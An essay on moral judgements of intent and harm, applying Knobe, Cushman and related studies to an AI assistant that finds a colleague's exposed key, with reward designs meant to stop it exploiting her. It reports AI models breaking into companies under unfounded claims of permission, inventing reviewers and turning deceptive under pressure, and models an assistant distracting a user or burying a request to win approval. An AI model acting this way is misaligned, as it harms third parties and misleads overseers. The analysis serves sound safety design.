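Two friends each drive home drunk and skid on an icy road. One hits a tree and the other hits a girl playing in the snow. In Massachusetts, the first could expect a $250 fine and the second at least two and a half years in prison for manslaughter, although they seem to have behaved equally badly. *Crime and punishment* (Cushman, 2008) starts from this puzzle. Cushman suspected that people judge how wrong an act is differently from how much punishment it deserves.

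In one of Cushman's stories, Jenny is in a sculpture class, welding a piece of metal that her partner is holding. She either wants to burn her partner's hand or does not, and she either thinks the heat will travel down the metal or does not. The partner either gets burned or happens to let go. Each volunteer on Cushman's website saw all eight combinations, each in a different story. Separate groups of 160 people rated how wrong the behaviour was, whether it was permissible, and how much blame and how much punishment the agent deserved. The table shows how much of the variation in ratings each factor explained.

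| Judgement | Belief that harm would follow | Desire for harm | Whether harm occurred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongness | 62% | 21% | 3% |
| Permissibility | 63% | 21% | 3% |
| Blame | 50% | 13% | 22% |
| Punishment | 38% | 30% | 20% |

Belief mattered more than desire in every row. Cushman finds this intuitive, since it is wrong to serve a guest a cake one believes is poisoned, even if one wishes the guest no harm. But serving the cake is not wrong if one merely hopes it is poisoned and has no belief at all that it is.

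These volunteers were closer to the knowing-use view than to the ill-will view. However, the people in the stories believed that harm would follow, so Cushman's results do not show how people would judge an assistant that knows Dana's key is private but expects no damage. The percentages also depend on the stories. If Jenny's partner had died in one version and escaped unhurt in the other, the outcome would presumably have counted for more.

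What the agent believed and wanted explained most of the permissibility ratings that Cushman's volunteers gave. Scanlon separates permissibility from the agent's state of mind, and he could reply that the volunteers confused the two in just the way he described.

Cushman then changed the cases in which the agent did no harm. Jenny's partner again lets go in time, but now picks up another piece of hot metal and gets burned anyway. People gave Jenny less blame and punishment in this version than when nobody got hurt, although she had done the same thing with the same thoughts. Their ratings of wrongness changed much less. Cushman explains this by proposing that we judge in two ways at once. We start from the harm and look for whoever caused it, and we also start from the act and consider the agent's state of mind. In his account, we blame Jenny somewhat less when we find another cause for the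 harm. By the same logic, someone who tried to destroy Dana's files would get less blame if a disk fault destroyed them first than if the files survived.

A recent review, *Mental states* (Kupfer et al., 2026), also finds that judgements of wrongness depend mainly on the agent's mental state. It adds that people sometimes infer that mental state from the outcome.

### Harmful side effects and helpful ones

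The best-known evidence that moral judgement affects how people see intention is the philosopher Joshua Knobe's *Intentional action and side effects in ordinary language* (2003). Knobe gave 78 people in a Manhattan park a story about the chairman of a company. In one version, a vice-president tells the chairman that a new programme will increase profits and also harm the environment. The chairman answers that he doesn't care at all about harming the environment and only wants to make as much profit as he can. In the other version, the programme will help the environment, and he cares just as little about that.

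When the environment was harmed, 82 per cent said that the chairman had harmed it intentionally, but when it benefited, only 23 per cent said that he had helped it intentionally. In a second experiment, 42 people judged a lieutenant who wanted to take a hill and did not care what happened to his soldiers. When taking the hill put the soldiers in the line of fire, 77 per cent said that he had put them there intentionally, but when it moved them out of the line of fire, 30 per cent said that he had moved them out intentionally. Across both experiments, on a scale from 0 to 6, people gave the agent an average of 4.8 for blame when the side effect was bad and 1.4 for praise when it was good.

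The result has held up well. Schmidt-Petri, Labarca-Pinto and Schröder (2026), in *Quantifying the Knobe effect*, gave the chairman's story to a random sample of 2,295 people in Germany. About 90 per cent called the harm intentional, but only about 8 per cent said the same of the help. FORRT's *Intentional action and side effects in ordinary language*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists two successful ones from 2018. But Rasouli Manesh, in *Examining the replicability of the knobe effect*, reports that the effect did not appear among 416 Iranian students. Only 26 students read each of the 16 stories, though that should have been enough to detect a difference as large as Knobe's. The stories or the language may explain the different result.

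Suppose a human colleague ran a data job that overwrote some of Dana's old files, knowing it would and not caring. By the formal definitions of Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner or of Ward and colleagues, he did not intend the loss. Most people would probably still say that he destroyed the files intentionally. A lawyer could call the loss obliquely intended, which is closer to ordinary speech, but oblique intent does not depend on whether the side effect is good or bad.

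### Damage that seems larger when someone meant it

*Intentional Harms Are Worse, Even When They're Not* (Ames and Fiske, 2013) examines whether people think a harm does more damage when it is intended. According to Scientific American's *A "Blame Bias" Distorts Our Judgment*, 80 people in the first study read about a chief executive whose bad investment cost his employees part of their pay. Some read that he had made a mistake, and others that he had done it on purpose so that the employees would work harder for future profits. The second group thought the pay cut did more damage to the employees and their families, although the amount was the same.

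The second group's judgement may be defensible, because employees whose boss has deliberately cut their pay may feel betrayed and have reason to fear that he will do it again. The Association for Psychological Science's *Intent to Harm* describes two further studies to which this defence does not apply, because participants only had to add up sums of money. They read about a town that had run out of water, saw its losses appear on a screen in quick succession, such as $80 for medical supplies and $600 for crops, and estimated the total. Those who thought a drought was responsible came within about $100 of it. Those who thought a man had diverted the water on purpose overestimated it by about $2,200. Paying people to be accurate did not remove the error, and neither did letting them state separately how much the man should pay as punishment.

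Legal training does not seem to stop people from judging harm as worse when it is intended. In *The impact of legal expertise on moral decision-making biases*, judges, attorneys and people without legal training all rated intentional harms as more severe than accidental ones, although the range of harms was the same. The judges and attorneys rated intentional harms about the same as the others did but accidental harms as less severe, so the gap between their ratings was wider. This is weaker evidence of error than the water study, because participants rated how harmful an action was, which has no correct answer.

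The effect could distort a dispute over Dana's files. If her employer believes that the assistant wanted to harm her, he may overestimate what she has lost. He may then treat the size of the loss as further proof of how bad the assistant was, thereby counting the same intention twice.

### Judging people by intentions and machines by outcomes

Participants in all these studies judged people. In *How humans judge machines*, Hidalgo et al. (2021) used 80 scenarios to compare how people in the United States react to the same action by a person and by a machine. They conclude that people judge humans by their intentions and machines by their outcomes.

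This slogan simplifies a statistical result, which the researchers explain in Scientific American's *Why We Forgive Humans More Readily Than Machines*. Their model predicts moral judgements from how much harm people saw in a scenario and how much intention. For machines, condemnation rises almost entirely with harm. For humans, it rises with harm multiplied by intention. Leaving out the constants, one can write this as

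condemnation of a machine ∝ harm

condemnation of a person ∝ harm × intention

Because people multiply harm by intention when they judge a person, they are lenient towards someone who causes serious harm without intending any. They are less lenient towards a machine because intention hardly affects how they judge it. Hidalgo adds in City Journal's *Man Judging Machine* that people tend to see human intention as all or nothing. They either think someone acted deliberately or excuse him completely, whereas they attribute less intention to a machine but never quite excuse it for an accident.

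These findings suggest that most people would excuse a human colleague who honestly thought Dana's key was for anyone to use, but would judge an AI assistant more harshly for the same mistake.

The model uses perceived harm, so people who judge machines by "outcomes" are not necessarily judging them more objectively than they judge each other. According to slides from ANITI (2022), an AI institute in Toulouse, people see more harm in violent scenarios when a machine is involved, so the figure for harm may already reflect the difference between humans and machines. The experiments also date from before most people had worked with an AI agent, so attitudes may have changed.

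People may have good reasons to judge accidents by machines more strictly. An assistant that misreads a folder's title will probably do so again, and so will its copies in other offices, whereas a colleague embarrassed by the same mistake will be more careful. Ignoring intention is harder to defend when nothing goes wrong. When Mythos 5 invented reviewers, the maintainer refused the code, so anyone judging it only by outcomes would have had little to complain about.

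### The AI, its user and its developer

In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) tested how people divide responsibility when a person and an AI both contribute to a crime. In their basic story, a user tells an AI system to make money, and the system decides to do it by hacking bank accounts. Fifty participants rated, from 0 to 100, how much each party caused the losses and how much it was to blame. The AI averaged 80 for causing the losses and 78 for blame, while the user averaged 42 and 45.

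Other groups read versions in which the user ordered the hacking or the human and the AI swapped roles. The average blame ratings were as follows.

| Story | Blame for the one giving instructions | Blame for the one doing the hacking |
|---|---|---|
| User orders AI to hack | 87 (human) | 47 (AI) |
| AI orders human to hack | 57 (AI) | 87 (human) |
| User asks AI for money, and AI chooses hacking | 50 (human) | 74 (AI) |
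| AI asks human for money, and human chooses hacking | 26 (AI) | 94 (human) |

People blamed the AI much more when it chose the crime than when it obeyed an order, but in every role they blamed it less than a human in the same role. Carro and Lagnado think this is because people see an AI as less autonomous. A human ordered to rob a bank can refuse, so if he obeys, we assume he shares the aim. The AI's ratings did not differ significantly between when it chose only the method and when it also came up with the goal, by deciding that it wanted money to gain power.

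Dana's assistant is most like the AI that chose its own method, since her colleague asked only for a finished data job. So people might blame the assistant more than the colleague, though hacking a bank is much more clearly a crime than using a key somebody left in a shared folder.

Michael Stuart and Markus Kneer studied in 2021 whether people ascribe guilty states of mind to robots. According to Carro and Lagnado, people judging an agricultural scenario blamed a robot less than a human or a corporation for the same decision. They may think the robot understood what it was doing but that understanding matters less in a robot. Carro and Lagnado's own results suggest that people do credit machines with some foresight. When the AI chose to hack, participants rated its ability to foresee the losses at 68, against 38 for the user. When it hacked on orders, its rating was only 52, while a human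 following the same order was rated 76. Being ordered to rob a bank should not make the losses harder to foresee, so participants may have inferred how much the AI knew from how much they blamed it.

Other studies that Carro and Lagnado cite had mixed results on whether people blame machines more than humans. In research from 2021 and 2025, people blamed automated cars more than their human users, and in a 2025 study of everyday collaboration, they also held the AI more responsible. But in a 2025 study of healthcare, they judged humans and machines about equally, so there may be no general rule about which gets more blame.

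Carro and Lagnado also added the AI's developer to the story. In one version, the developer's tests had shown that the system could attack banks, and the company released it anyway to beat its competitors. In another, the company had never run the tests. The Model Penal Code would probably treat the first company as reckless and the second as at worst negligent, but participants gave the two similar ratings for causing the losses and for blame. (The comparison is not perfect, because the user ordered the hacking in the first version and only asked for money in the second.)

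Mentioning the developer reduced people's ratings of the user but hardly changed their ratings of the AI. This somewhat eases the worry that talk of "rogue" AI shields developers, since people who saw the AI as a major cause still held the developer responsible. But the story they read included exactly what the developer had done wrong, which a company may leave out of a press release.

In the last study, the researchers described the AI as two parts, a language model that planned the hacking and a tool that carried it out. Blame for the user who had only asked for money fell from 50 to 28, although he had done nothing different.

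### Intuitions as evidence

None of these experiments can establish what is right. Even if nine in ten Germans say that the chairman harmed the environment intentionally, they could be wrong. Knobe wrote that ordinary language is not "a court of final appeal", though he thought it could give some useful guidance.

Intuitions must arguably count as some evidence, because ethics has little else to start from. Thomson asks her readers to agree that Alfred may give his wife the cure, and McMahan asks his to agree that the bystander must free the man on the track. Anyone who dismisses such judgements and relies on general principles still has to explain why those principles are true, and will probably say that they seem right.

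On this argument, a judgement deserves more weight if many people share it, hold it calmly and keep it after thinking it over. The judgement that intention matters to blame does well by this standard. In *Moral contamination*, participants read about someone who knocked a child to the ground and broke the child's arm. On average, they rated blame at 6.6 if the person did it intentionally and 0.9 if not. Only a very good argument could show that they were wrong to see any difference.

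People's intuitions are better evidence of what a word means than of how wrong an act is. If nearly all competent speakers called the swindler malicious even after hearing that he bore his victim no grudge, it would be hard to argue that malice in ordinary speech requires ill will, though they could still be wrong about how badly he had behaved.

### Reasons to distrust these intuitions

The opposing argument is that an intuition is evidence only if it depends on the thing it is supposed to be about, and several of these intuitions seem to depend on something else. People blamed Jenny less because her partner later picked up a different piece of metal, and they blamed the user less because someone described the AI as two parts. Schmidt-Petri and colleagues found that the strength of the Knobe effect varies with, among other things, whether the person answering is a manager, but the respondent's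 job can hardly affect whether the chairman acted intentionally.

Although some of the effects replicate well, replication doesn't show that they were measured accurately, because a flawed method can repeat the same error, as a bathroom scale does when it reads five kilos too heavy every morning.

The Knobe effect also creates a risk of circular reasoning. People often say that an act was worse because it was intentional, but if they call it intentional partly because they already think it bad, the intention is not an independent reason to condemn it. *Two Distinct Moral Mechanisms for Ascribing and Denying Intentionality* argues, from behavioural and brain evidence, that emotion leads people to call bad consequences intentional, while they call good ones unintentional because of what they consider statistically normal. It concludes that this matters for criminal law and for philosophical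 arguments about terror bombing.

This may be too hard on the people in the park. The two chairmen use the same words, but only the one who hears that his plan will do harm, rather than also do good, has been given a reason to stop. By overriding that reason, he shows the kind of disregard that Strawson thought we resent. Perhaps people who call the harm intentional are noticing this difference and using the nearest available word for it. Philosophers still disagree about whether they are making a mistake.

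Seeing both stories may make people more careful. In *Intensity of Caring About an Action's Side-Effect Mediates Attributions of Actor's Intentions*, the same 81 people judged both chairmen. About 36 per cent said the first chairman harmed the environment intentionally, and 9 per cent said the second helped it intentionally. The difference remained, but most people did not call even the harm intentional. Knobe asked different people, so the answers may have differed for other reasons.

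Double effect relies partly on the distinction between direct harm and harm as a by-product, and this distinction also has some popular support. *Perceived morality of direct versus indirect harm* reports two preregistered replications, with 46 students in Hong Kong and 314 Americans online, in which people judged harm more leniently when it was a by-product. The effect was moderate, at about half a standard deviation. This shows that the intuition is not limited to defenders of double effect, but a moderate preference is weak support for a strict moral rule.

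The clearest error in any of these studies is the one about the water shortage, because a sum has a correct answer. It gives us reason to distrust people's estimates of damage after they have heard about a culprit, but not their belief that a deliberate act is more blameworthy than a careless one, since that belief doesn't depend on thinking the damage was greater. Someone estimating the value of Dana's files should therefore do so before hearing how she lost them, while someone deciding whether to keep trusting the assistant needs a full account of what happened.

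## Designing AI systems that do not take advantage of people

Dana's employer would be better off with an assistant that had no reason to exploit her mistake. In the earlier numerical example, finishing the data job was worth 10 to the assistant. Distracting Dana while using her key scored 8, using the key quietly scored 5, and asking her scored 4. A developer could change this order by making the assistant count her loss, by removing its reason to tamper with her attention, or by crediting it only for success she has permitted. The table shows the effect of each change, where *w* is the weight the assistant gives to her loss.

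| Option | Harm penalty | Attention baseline | Permission rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask her | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Use the key quietly | 5 − 5*w* | 5 | 0 |
| Use the key and distract her | 8 − 5*w* | 4 | −1 |

### A penalty for harm

Suppose that Dana loses 5 whenever the assistant uses her key. With a harm penalty, the assistant chooses the action *a* that maximises

E[U(*a*)] − *w* · L(*a*)

where E[U(*a*)] is the payoff it expected before and L(*a*) is her loss. Distraction is then worth 8 − 5*w*, so the assistant asks her only if *w* is more than 0.8.

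An assistant that wanted Dana harmed would have a negative *w*, and one that didn't care would have a *w* of zero. On the ill-will view, a designer therefore only has to keep *w* from being negative for the assistant not to be malicious. But at any *w* below 0.8, the assistant will still distract her. It will never choose to use the key quietly, because the penalty is the same either way and distracting her always scores 3 higher. A developer who sets *w* even slightly too low therefore gets the worst behaviour.

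The right weight also depends on how much the job is worth. If it were worth 100, distraction would be worth 89 and asking 40, so *w* would have to be above 9.8. The developer must also measure what Dana stands to lose, or rely on the assistant's estimate. If the assistant puts her loss at 2 instead of 5, it will choose distraction even with a *w* of 1, which counts her loss as fully as its own gain.

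This approach is a version of the view that judges conduct without asking about intent, and it considers only effects. It therefore leaves out the wrong of using Dana's account without permission if no files are lost.

### Holding attention at its baseline

In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) call part of a situation *delicate* if it is hard to specify a reward for it and easy to do harm by deliberately changing it. Their example is a person's political beliefs, and Dana's attention fits too. They would calculate the assistant's reward as if it had not affected her attention, so that it gains nothing by changing it. Designers then don't have to define the right sort of attention to reward.

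In symbols, the assistant maximises

E[U(*a*, Z<sub>*ā*</sub>)]

where Z is the delicate state, *ā* is some default action, and Z<sub>*ā*</sub> is the value Z would have had if the assistant had taken the default. An action can affect the reward along several causal paths, and only the paths that avoid Z count, which is why they call the objective path-specific.

Dana fails to notice half the time when the assistant doesn't distract her. Distracting her is then worth 0.5 × 10 − 1 = 4, because the effort subtracts 1 and the assistant gets no credit for making her less likely to notice. Using the key quietly is still worth 5, so the assistant does that. It no longer has an incentive to cause a mistake, but it still has an incentive to exploit one it finds.

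The same thing happens in an example that Farquhar and colleagues use to illustrate their method. An agent wants to reach an ice-cream cone before it melts. The long path earns a reward of 1 and the short path earns 10, but a person is standing on the short path, next to a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river. An agent that calculates its reward as if the person were still on the path takes the long one. But if the person ends up in the river for some other reason, including a random slip by the agent itself, the agent takes the short path. Farquhar and colleagues say this is often desirable, since the agent should adapt to changes it did not set out to cause, but Dana would not want it.

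The gap is not surprising, because they say the method creates an agent that does not *intend* to affect the delicate state, in Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's sense. Under that definition, an assistant that merely finds a mistake did not intend it. The method therefore addresses only the part of the knowing-use view that condemns inducing mistakes.

To use it, a developer has to estimate how attentive Dana would otherwise have been. Farquhar and colleagues suggest three ways:

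- Simulate what would have happened under some other policy that the developer trusts.
- Use a rule about how such things usually develop, such as how often office workers notice an exposed key.
- Assume that nothing changes from the start of the job.

The estimate must not depend on what the assistant does, or the assistant will again have a reason to interfere. For more than one step, experiments alone can't determine the required quantity, so the developer also needs a simulation or further assumptions.

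An AI system with no motive to influence people can still influence them as a side effect. Farquhar and colleagues tested the method on a simulated recommendation service whose users became more interested in whatever topics it showed them. All three ways of setting the baseline slowed the change in users' tastes with little loss of accuracy, and they added less than 15 per cent to training time. But even random recommendations changed tastes somewhat. Similarly, an assistant with no reason to distract Dana might still send her so many sincere questions that she overlooks the key.

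A developer could try to close the larger gap by choosing a different baseline. Suppose the assistant calculated its reward as if Dana were fully attentive and informed. In that calculation, she would always stop it from using her key. Quiet use would be worth 0 and distracting her −1, so the assistant would ask her. But a chess program built this way would gain nothing from an opponent's blunder. The developer would still have to specify which mistakes people have given others permission to take advantage of.

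### Counting only authorised success

The permission rule makes that question explicit. Let J be 1 if the job is finished and 0 if not, let A be 1 if everyone whose property the assistant used had agreed to it and 0 if not, and let *c*(*a*) be the cost of the effort. The assistant maximises

E[10 · J · A − *c*(*a*)]

Quiet use is now worth 0 because A is 0. Distraction is worth −1 because the assistant makes an effort and gains nothing. Asking is still worth 4, so it is the only option worth more than 0.

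This comes closest to the knowing-use view, because it removes the gain from treating an error as permission, but it doesn't require anyone to find out what the assistant knew. An assistant that reasonably took a key from a folder called "team logins" would score 0 if the key turned out to be Dana's. That would be a harsh punishment for a person, but in training a low score hurts no customer and may teach the assistant to check.

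The developer needs a reliable way to measure A, and Opus 4.7's unfounded claims of permission showed that the assistant's own opinion is not reliable. It would be safer for Dana's employer to give the assistant its own key and list the accounts that each job may use. Any account not on the list would be forbidden until someone with the right to add it did so.

The permission rule also creates a new incentive to exploit Dana's inattention, because the assistant now gains from her approval. Suppose the assistant can hide its request among forty routine ones on a Friday afternoon, which lowers its score by 1 but raises the chance of approval from 0.4 to 0.9. The hidden request is then worth 0.9 × 10 − 1 = 8, the same as distraction was worth at the start. Combining the permission rule with the attention baseline removes this incentive. If the assistant gets credit only for the approval rate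 that a plain request would have had, hiding the request is worth 0.4 × 10 − 1 = 3, which is less than the 4 that a plain request is worth.

A penalty for harm is still useful. Dana might read the request carefully and agree to it even though neither she nor the assistant has mentioned that the job will overwrite some of her files. An assistant that gives weight to her loss has a reason to look for that problem and tell her about it.

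### What developers ask of current models

Few tasks people give a general assistant have payoffs as clearly defined as these, so developers of large models also describe the conduct they want in prose and train the models on that description.

Anthropic describes its aims for Claude in *Claude's Constitution*, written mainly for the models. It distinguishes *principals*, whose instructions Claude should act on, from other people, whose interests still count. The principals are Anthropic, the businesses that build products on Claude ("operators") and users. An operator may limit what Claude does for users but may not direct it to work against their interests. Regardless of the operator's instructions, Claude should by default not deceive users in ways that could really harm them, or manipulate them against their interests by creating false urgency, exploiting their emotions or making threats.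 Anthropic also doesn't want Claude to encourage people to rely on it in ways they would not endorse on reflection.

Dana is not a principal when her colleague gives the assistant the job. Anthropic asks Claude to keep caring about the wellbeing of people who are not its principals. In a negotiation, for example, Claude should be honest and considerate towards the other side without representing their interests.

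In its *Model Spec* (2025), OpenAI said it would not allow people to use its models for targeted or large-scale manipulation, or to undermine human autonomy. The new version, published on 29 October 2026 and announced in OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, is organised around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), minimising harm includes taking account of the foreseeable consequences of a model's actions, and care extends to the people those actions affect.

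OpenAI gives examples of what this means for agents. Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* reports one in which a user wants ChatGPT to get a $150 ticket-change fee cancelled by any means. Customer service says that only bereaved travellers are exempt. ChatGPT may not invent a death in the family, and has to admit failure and ask whether the user will pay. In another example, the model agrees a budget of $4,000 and a time limit of 24 hours before booking a business trip to London. It may not exceed either, even if doing so would serve the user's interests.

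Some of the examples protect people who never use the product. In one, the user's friend Leo has recently stopped drinking. ChatGPT should use this information about his weakness to help him, by suggesting a suitable birthday plan, such as ramen and mini-golf, and writing an invitation that doesn't mention his sobriety.

Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) reports that the new version also gives clearer guidance on authorisation and makes controlling side effects a "user-level" principle. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, explains that it used to be a "root-level" principle and that users can explicitly override user-level ones. He regrets the change but reports an assessment that it makes no practical difference. The change could matter to Dana, because the user in her case is the colleague who wants the job done, and he has no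 right to waive protections on her behalf. But thezvi says the company's "red lines" have not changed, and the value of minimising harm still applies.

He also complains that many of the new examples have answers too obvious to teach a model much about difficult cases. The invented bereavement is one such example, since almost everyone would call it a lie. The case of an assistant that finds an unguarded key is harder, because the assistant could use the key without lying to anyone.

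Anthropic and OpenAI rely on different views of what goes wrong. Anthropic mostly prefers to cultivate good values and judgement. This goes beyond the ill-will view by asking for goodwill, which Véliz would doubt a machine can have. OpenAI relies more on boundaries, permission and foreseeable consequences, which is nearer to an objective standard, although it also asks models to understand what people value.

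Anthropic says that firm rules make most sense when mistakes would have severe consequences, when individual judgement may not be robust enough, or when a lack of firm commitments would encourage manipulation. The second condition seems to apply to using other people's passwords. The models that broke into real companies in 2026 misjudged whether they had permission. A rule against using any credential not issued for the job would sometimes stop an assistant from doing something harmless, but it would leave much less room for self-serving judgement.

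### Whether models comply

OpenAI says its current models do not yet fully reflect the new Spec, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*. Anthropic likewise warns that Claude may not always live up to the constitution.

The most useful published evidence on authorisation comes from Anthropic's replays of the Opus 4.7 break-in. A notice refusing access prevented most of the attacks, and a ban from the operator prevented all of them. But Dana did not put a notice on her key, because she did not know it was exposed. A model that respects only explicit refusals will therefore fail to protect people when they have been careless.

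Anthropic's newer models did better than Mythos 5 in the company's simulation of the incidents, but they still did severe harm in about a third of runs. GPT-5.5 became far more deceptive under pressure on SWE-DeceptionBench. These tests covered particular kinds of misconduct in settings that made it more likely, so the figures don't measure how often the models comply with either company's document in general.

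A test closer to Dana's case would vary one fact at a time. The key would be private in some runs and shared in others, Dana would sometimes be watching and sometimes away, and the assistant could always ask. The testers would count how often the assistant used a private key. They would also count how often it refused a shared one, because otherwise an assistant that never did anything would get a perfect score.

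Detecting rare misconduct takes many test runs. If an assistant misbehaved at random in 0.025 per cent of runs, about the rate Anthropic found in Mythos 5's training, testers would need about 12,000 runs for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once.

### Authorised security testing

Suppose a company hires a tester to find out whether its staff would give away their passwords, and the tester uses an AI agent. The agent has to exploit mistakes and probably induce some, for example by sending a convincing message about a parcel. An attention baseline would remove the agent's reason to send the message. The permission rule allows the message as long as someone with the authority to approve it has agreed.

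The employer can agree to a test of its own systems and of how staff use their work accounts. It can't agree on behalf of a supplier whose system is connected to its own, and it has no right to open an employee's personal email. The agent should therefore work from a list of targets that the employer has approved, and treat anything else as out of bounds, even if the agent can reach it.

Permission to test also doesn't cover every way of testing. A message telling Dana that her daughter is in hospital would probably get her password faster than one about a parcel. But the employer could learn nearly as much from the parcel message, and Dana could reasonably complain about the hospital message even if nobody kept her password. The harm penalty helps here by making the agent choose the less cruel of two authorised methods.

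### Negotiating for a user

An AI agent buying a car for its user may keep quiet about the most the user would pay. The seller knows that buyers have a limit and don't reveal it, so the agent's silence doesn't mislead him. But the agent must not invent a rival offer, because that would deceive the seller in a way he had not agreed to risk.

The attention baseline enforces this only crudely. Suppose the developer treats all the seller's beliefs as delicate, so that the agent gets no credit for changing them. The agent then has no reason to lie about a rival offer, but it also has no reason to point out that the tyres are worn, which is true and ought to lower the price. To fix this, the developer would have to protect the seller only against false or misleading influence, and deciding what counts as misleading is the sort of problem the method was meant to avoid.

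The case is harder if the seller is also using an agent. Suppose the seller's program has a fault that makes it drop its price by 5 per cent each time anyone repeats the same question. A buyer's agent that discovers this could repeat a question twenty times and get the car for a little over a third of the original price. The seller loses that money, even if his program has no feelings to hurt. It seems right to ask whether he would regard the repeated questions as bargaining if he were watching. He might accept a discount won by a good argument about the tyres, but not one won by repeating a question.

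### Correcting a pricing error

An agent's duty to its user can conflict with its duty not to take advantage of other people. For example, a user might tell an agent to buy the cheapest suitable camera, and the agent might find one labelled £60, with a digit missing, that every other shop sells for about £600. Buying it without mentioning the error would take advantage of the shopkeeper, but telling him would probably lose the user a bargain.

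The conflict is smaller than it looks, because an English court would probably not hold the shopkeeper to a price that the buyer knew was a mistake. The agent can ask him to confirm the price before it pays. If he says that the camera is old stock and he wants it gone, the user gets it for £60 without taking advantage of him. Asking also fits a fair reading of being honest and considerate to the other side without representing its interests. An agent that advised the shopkeeper on how to get more for his other cameras would be representing him.

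If the user says not to ask, the agent should decline to buy at that price, since the user can't authorise it to use an error that the shopkeeper hasn't agreed to bear. It is much less clear that the agent should warn the shop behind the user's back. A human assistant in the same position might well refuse to place the order and do nothing more.

Many low prices look suspicious but are not clearly mistakes. A 90 per cent discount might be an error or a clearance sale, and a shop would soon tire of agents querying every bargain. A reasonable agent would query a low price only when the sum is large and an error is by far the most likely explanation. It should be at least somewhat suspicious of its own reasoning if it always queries errors that cost its user money but always finds an innocent explanation for errors that save its user money.

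### Persuasion for someone's own good

People sometimes want an assistant to influence them. Clubic describes an example from the new Model Spec in which a user has asked ChatGPT to stop him from ordering sweets on impulse. When he later asks for a chocolate fondant, ChatGPT should check once and then order it if he confirms. If he wants cupcakes for his child's class, it should order them without asking.

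The harm penalty gives the wrong answer when manipulating someone would benefit them. Suppose using Dana's inattention would benefit her by 5, perhaps because the assistant would move her to a cheaper pension plan that she keeps refusing to consider. The penalty becomes a bonus, and distraction is worth 8 + 5*w*, so the assistant has more reason to manipulate her the more it cares about her welfare. An assistant that cares about people therefore also needs limits on how it may influence them, which is presumably why Anthropic asks for care about wellbeing without paternalism or dishonesty.

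The permission rule works better, but someone has to decide which permission counts. The man who wants the fondant gave one instruction on Monday and a conflicting one on Friday. OpenAI would have the assistant follow the later instruction after asking a single question. That is sensible for a dessert, but a compulsive gambler might reasonably want more protection. He could agree beforehand to a one-day delay before the assistant moves money to a betting site, and the delay would still be his own decision. The assistant should not frighten him with invented statistics, even if they would work better.

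An assistant may have to let someone make a mistake. Clubic mentions a user who is about to send an angry email that he may regret. ChatGPT should help him think it over without substituting its prediction for his decision. It can point out that the email may end a friendship, in case he has overlooked that, but he decides whether to send it.

### Whether a duty to point out mistakes is too strong

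An assistant that must not use Dana's key could still leave it where it is and say nothing. Dana would be protected from that assistant, but the next one could still use the key. A warning takes only one message, which is one reason to require assistants to point out every mistake they see.

Such a duty would be too strong, mainly because assistants see so much. One that reads an entire shared drive might find 200 mistakes in a day, most of them misspellings and out-of-date phone numbers. If Dana spent a minute on each, it would take her more than three hours. She would probably stop reading the warnings and could miss the one about her key. An assistant could even distract her this way deliberately while appearing helpful. Anthropic wants Claude to avoid checking in more than necessary on simple tasks.

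Warning people about their mistakes can also reveal information. An assistant that tells a stranger about an error in his medical form reveals that it has read the form. If a lawyer's assistant notices a weak argument in the other side's papers, the client is entitled to have it stay silent, because each side has agreed to look after its own case.

A narrower duty avoids most of these problems. An assistant owes its own user the most. Anthropic, for example, wants Claude to point out other bugs it notices while fixing one, though not necessarily to fix them. An assistant should warn a third party when the likely loss is serious, the person probably doesn't know, giving the warning would be a small burden, and the two sides haven't agreed that each will catch its own mistakes of that kind. Dana's key meets all four conditions, and the misspellings fail the first. The assistant would have no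 duty to look for mistakes, because looking would mean reading even more of other people's files.

The duty not to exploit a mistake has to be firmer than the duty to report it. If an assistant wrongly decides that a warning isn't worth Dana's time, she is no worse off than if it had never opened the folder, but if it uses her key, she may be much worse off. Her colleague might tell the assistant not to bother her until the job is finished. It could hold a question about formatting until then, but it could still send a short message about an exposed key, because that does him no harm he could fairly object to.
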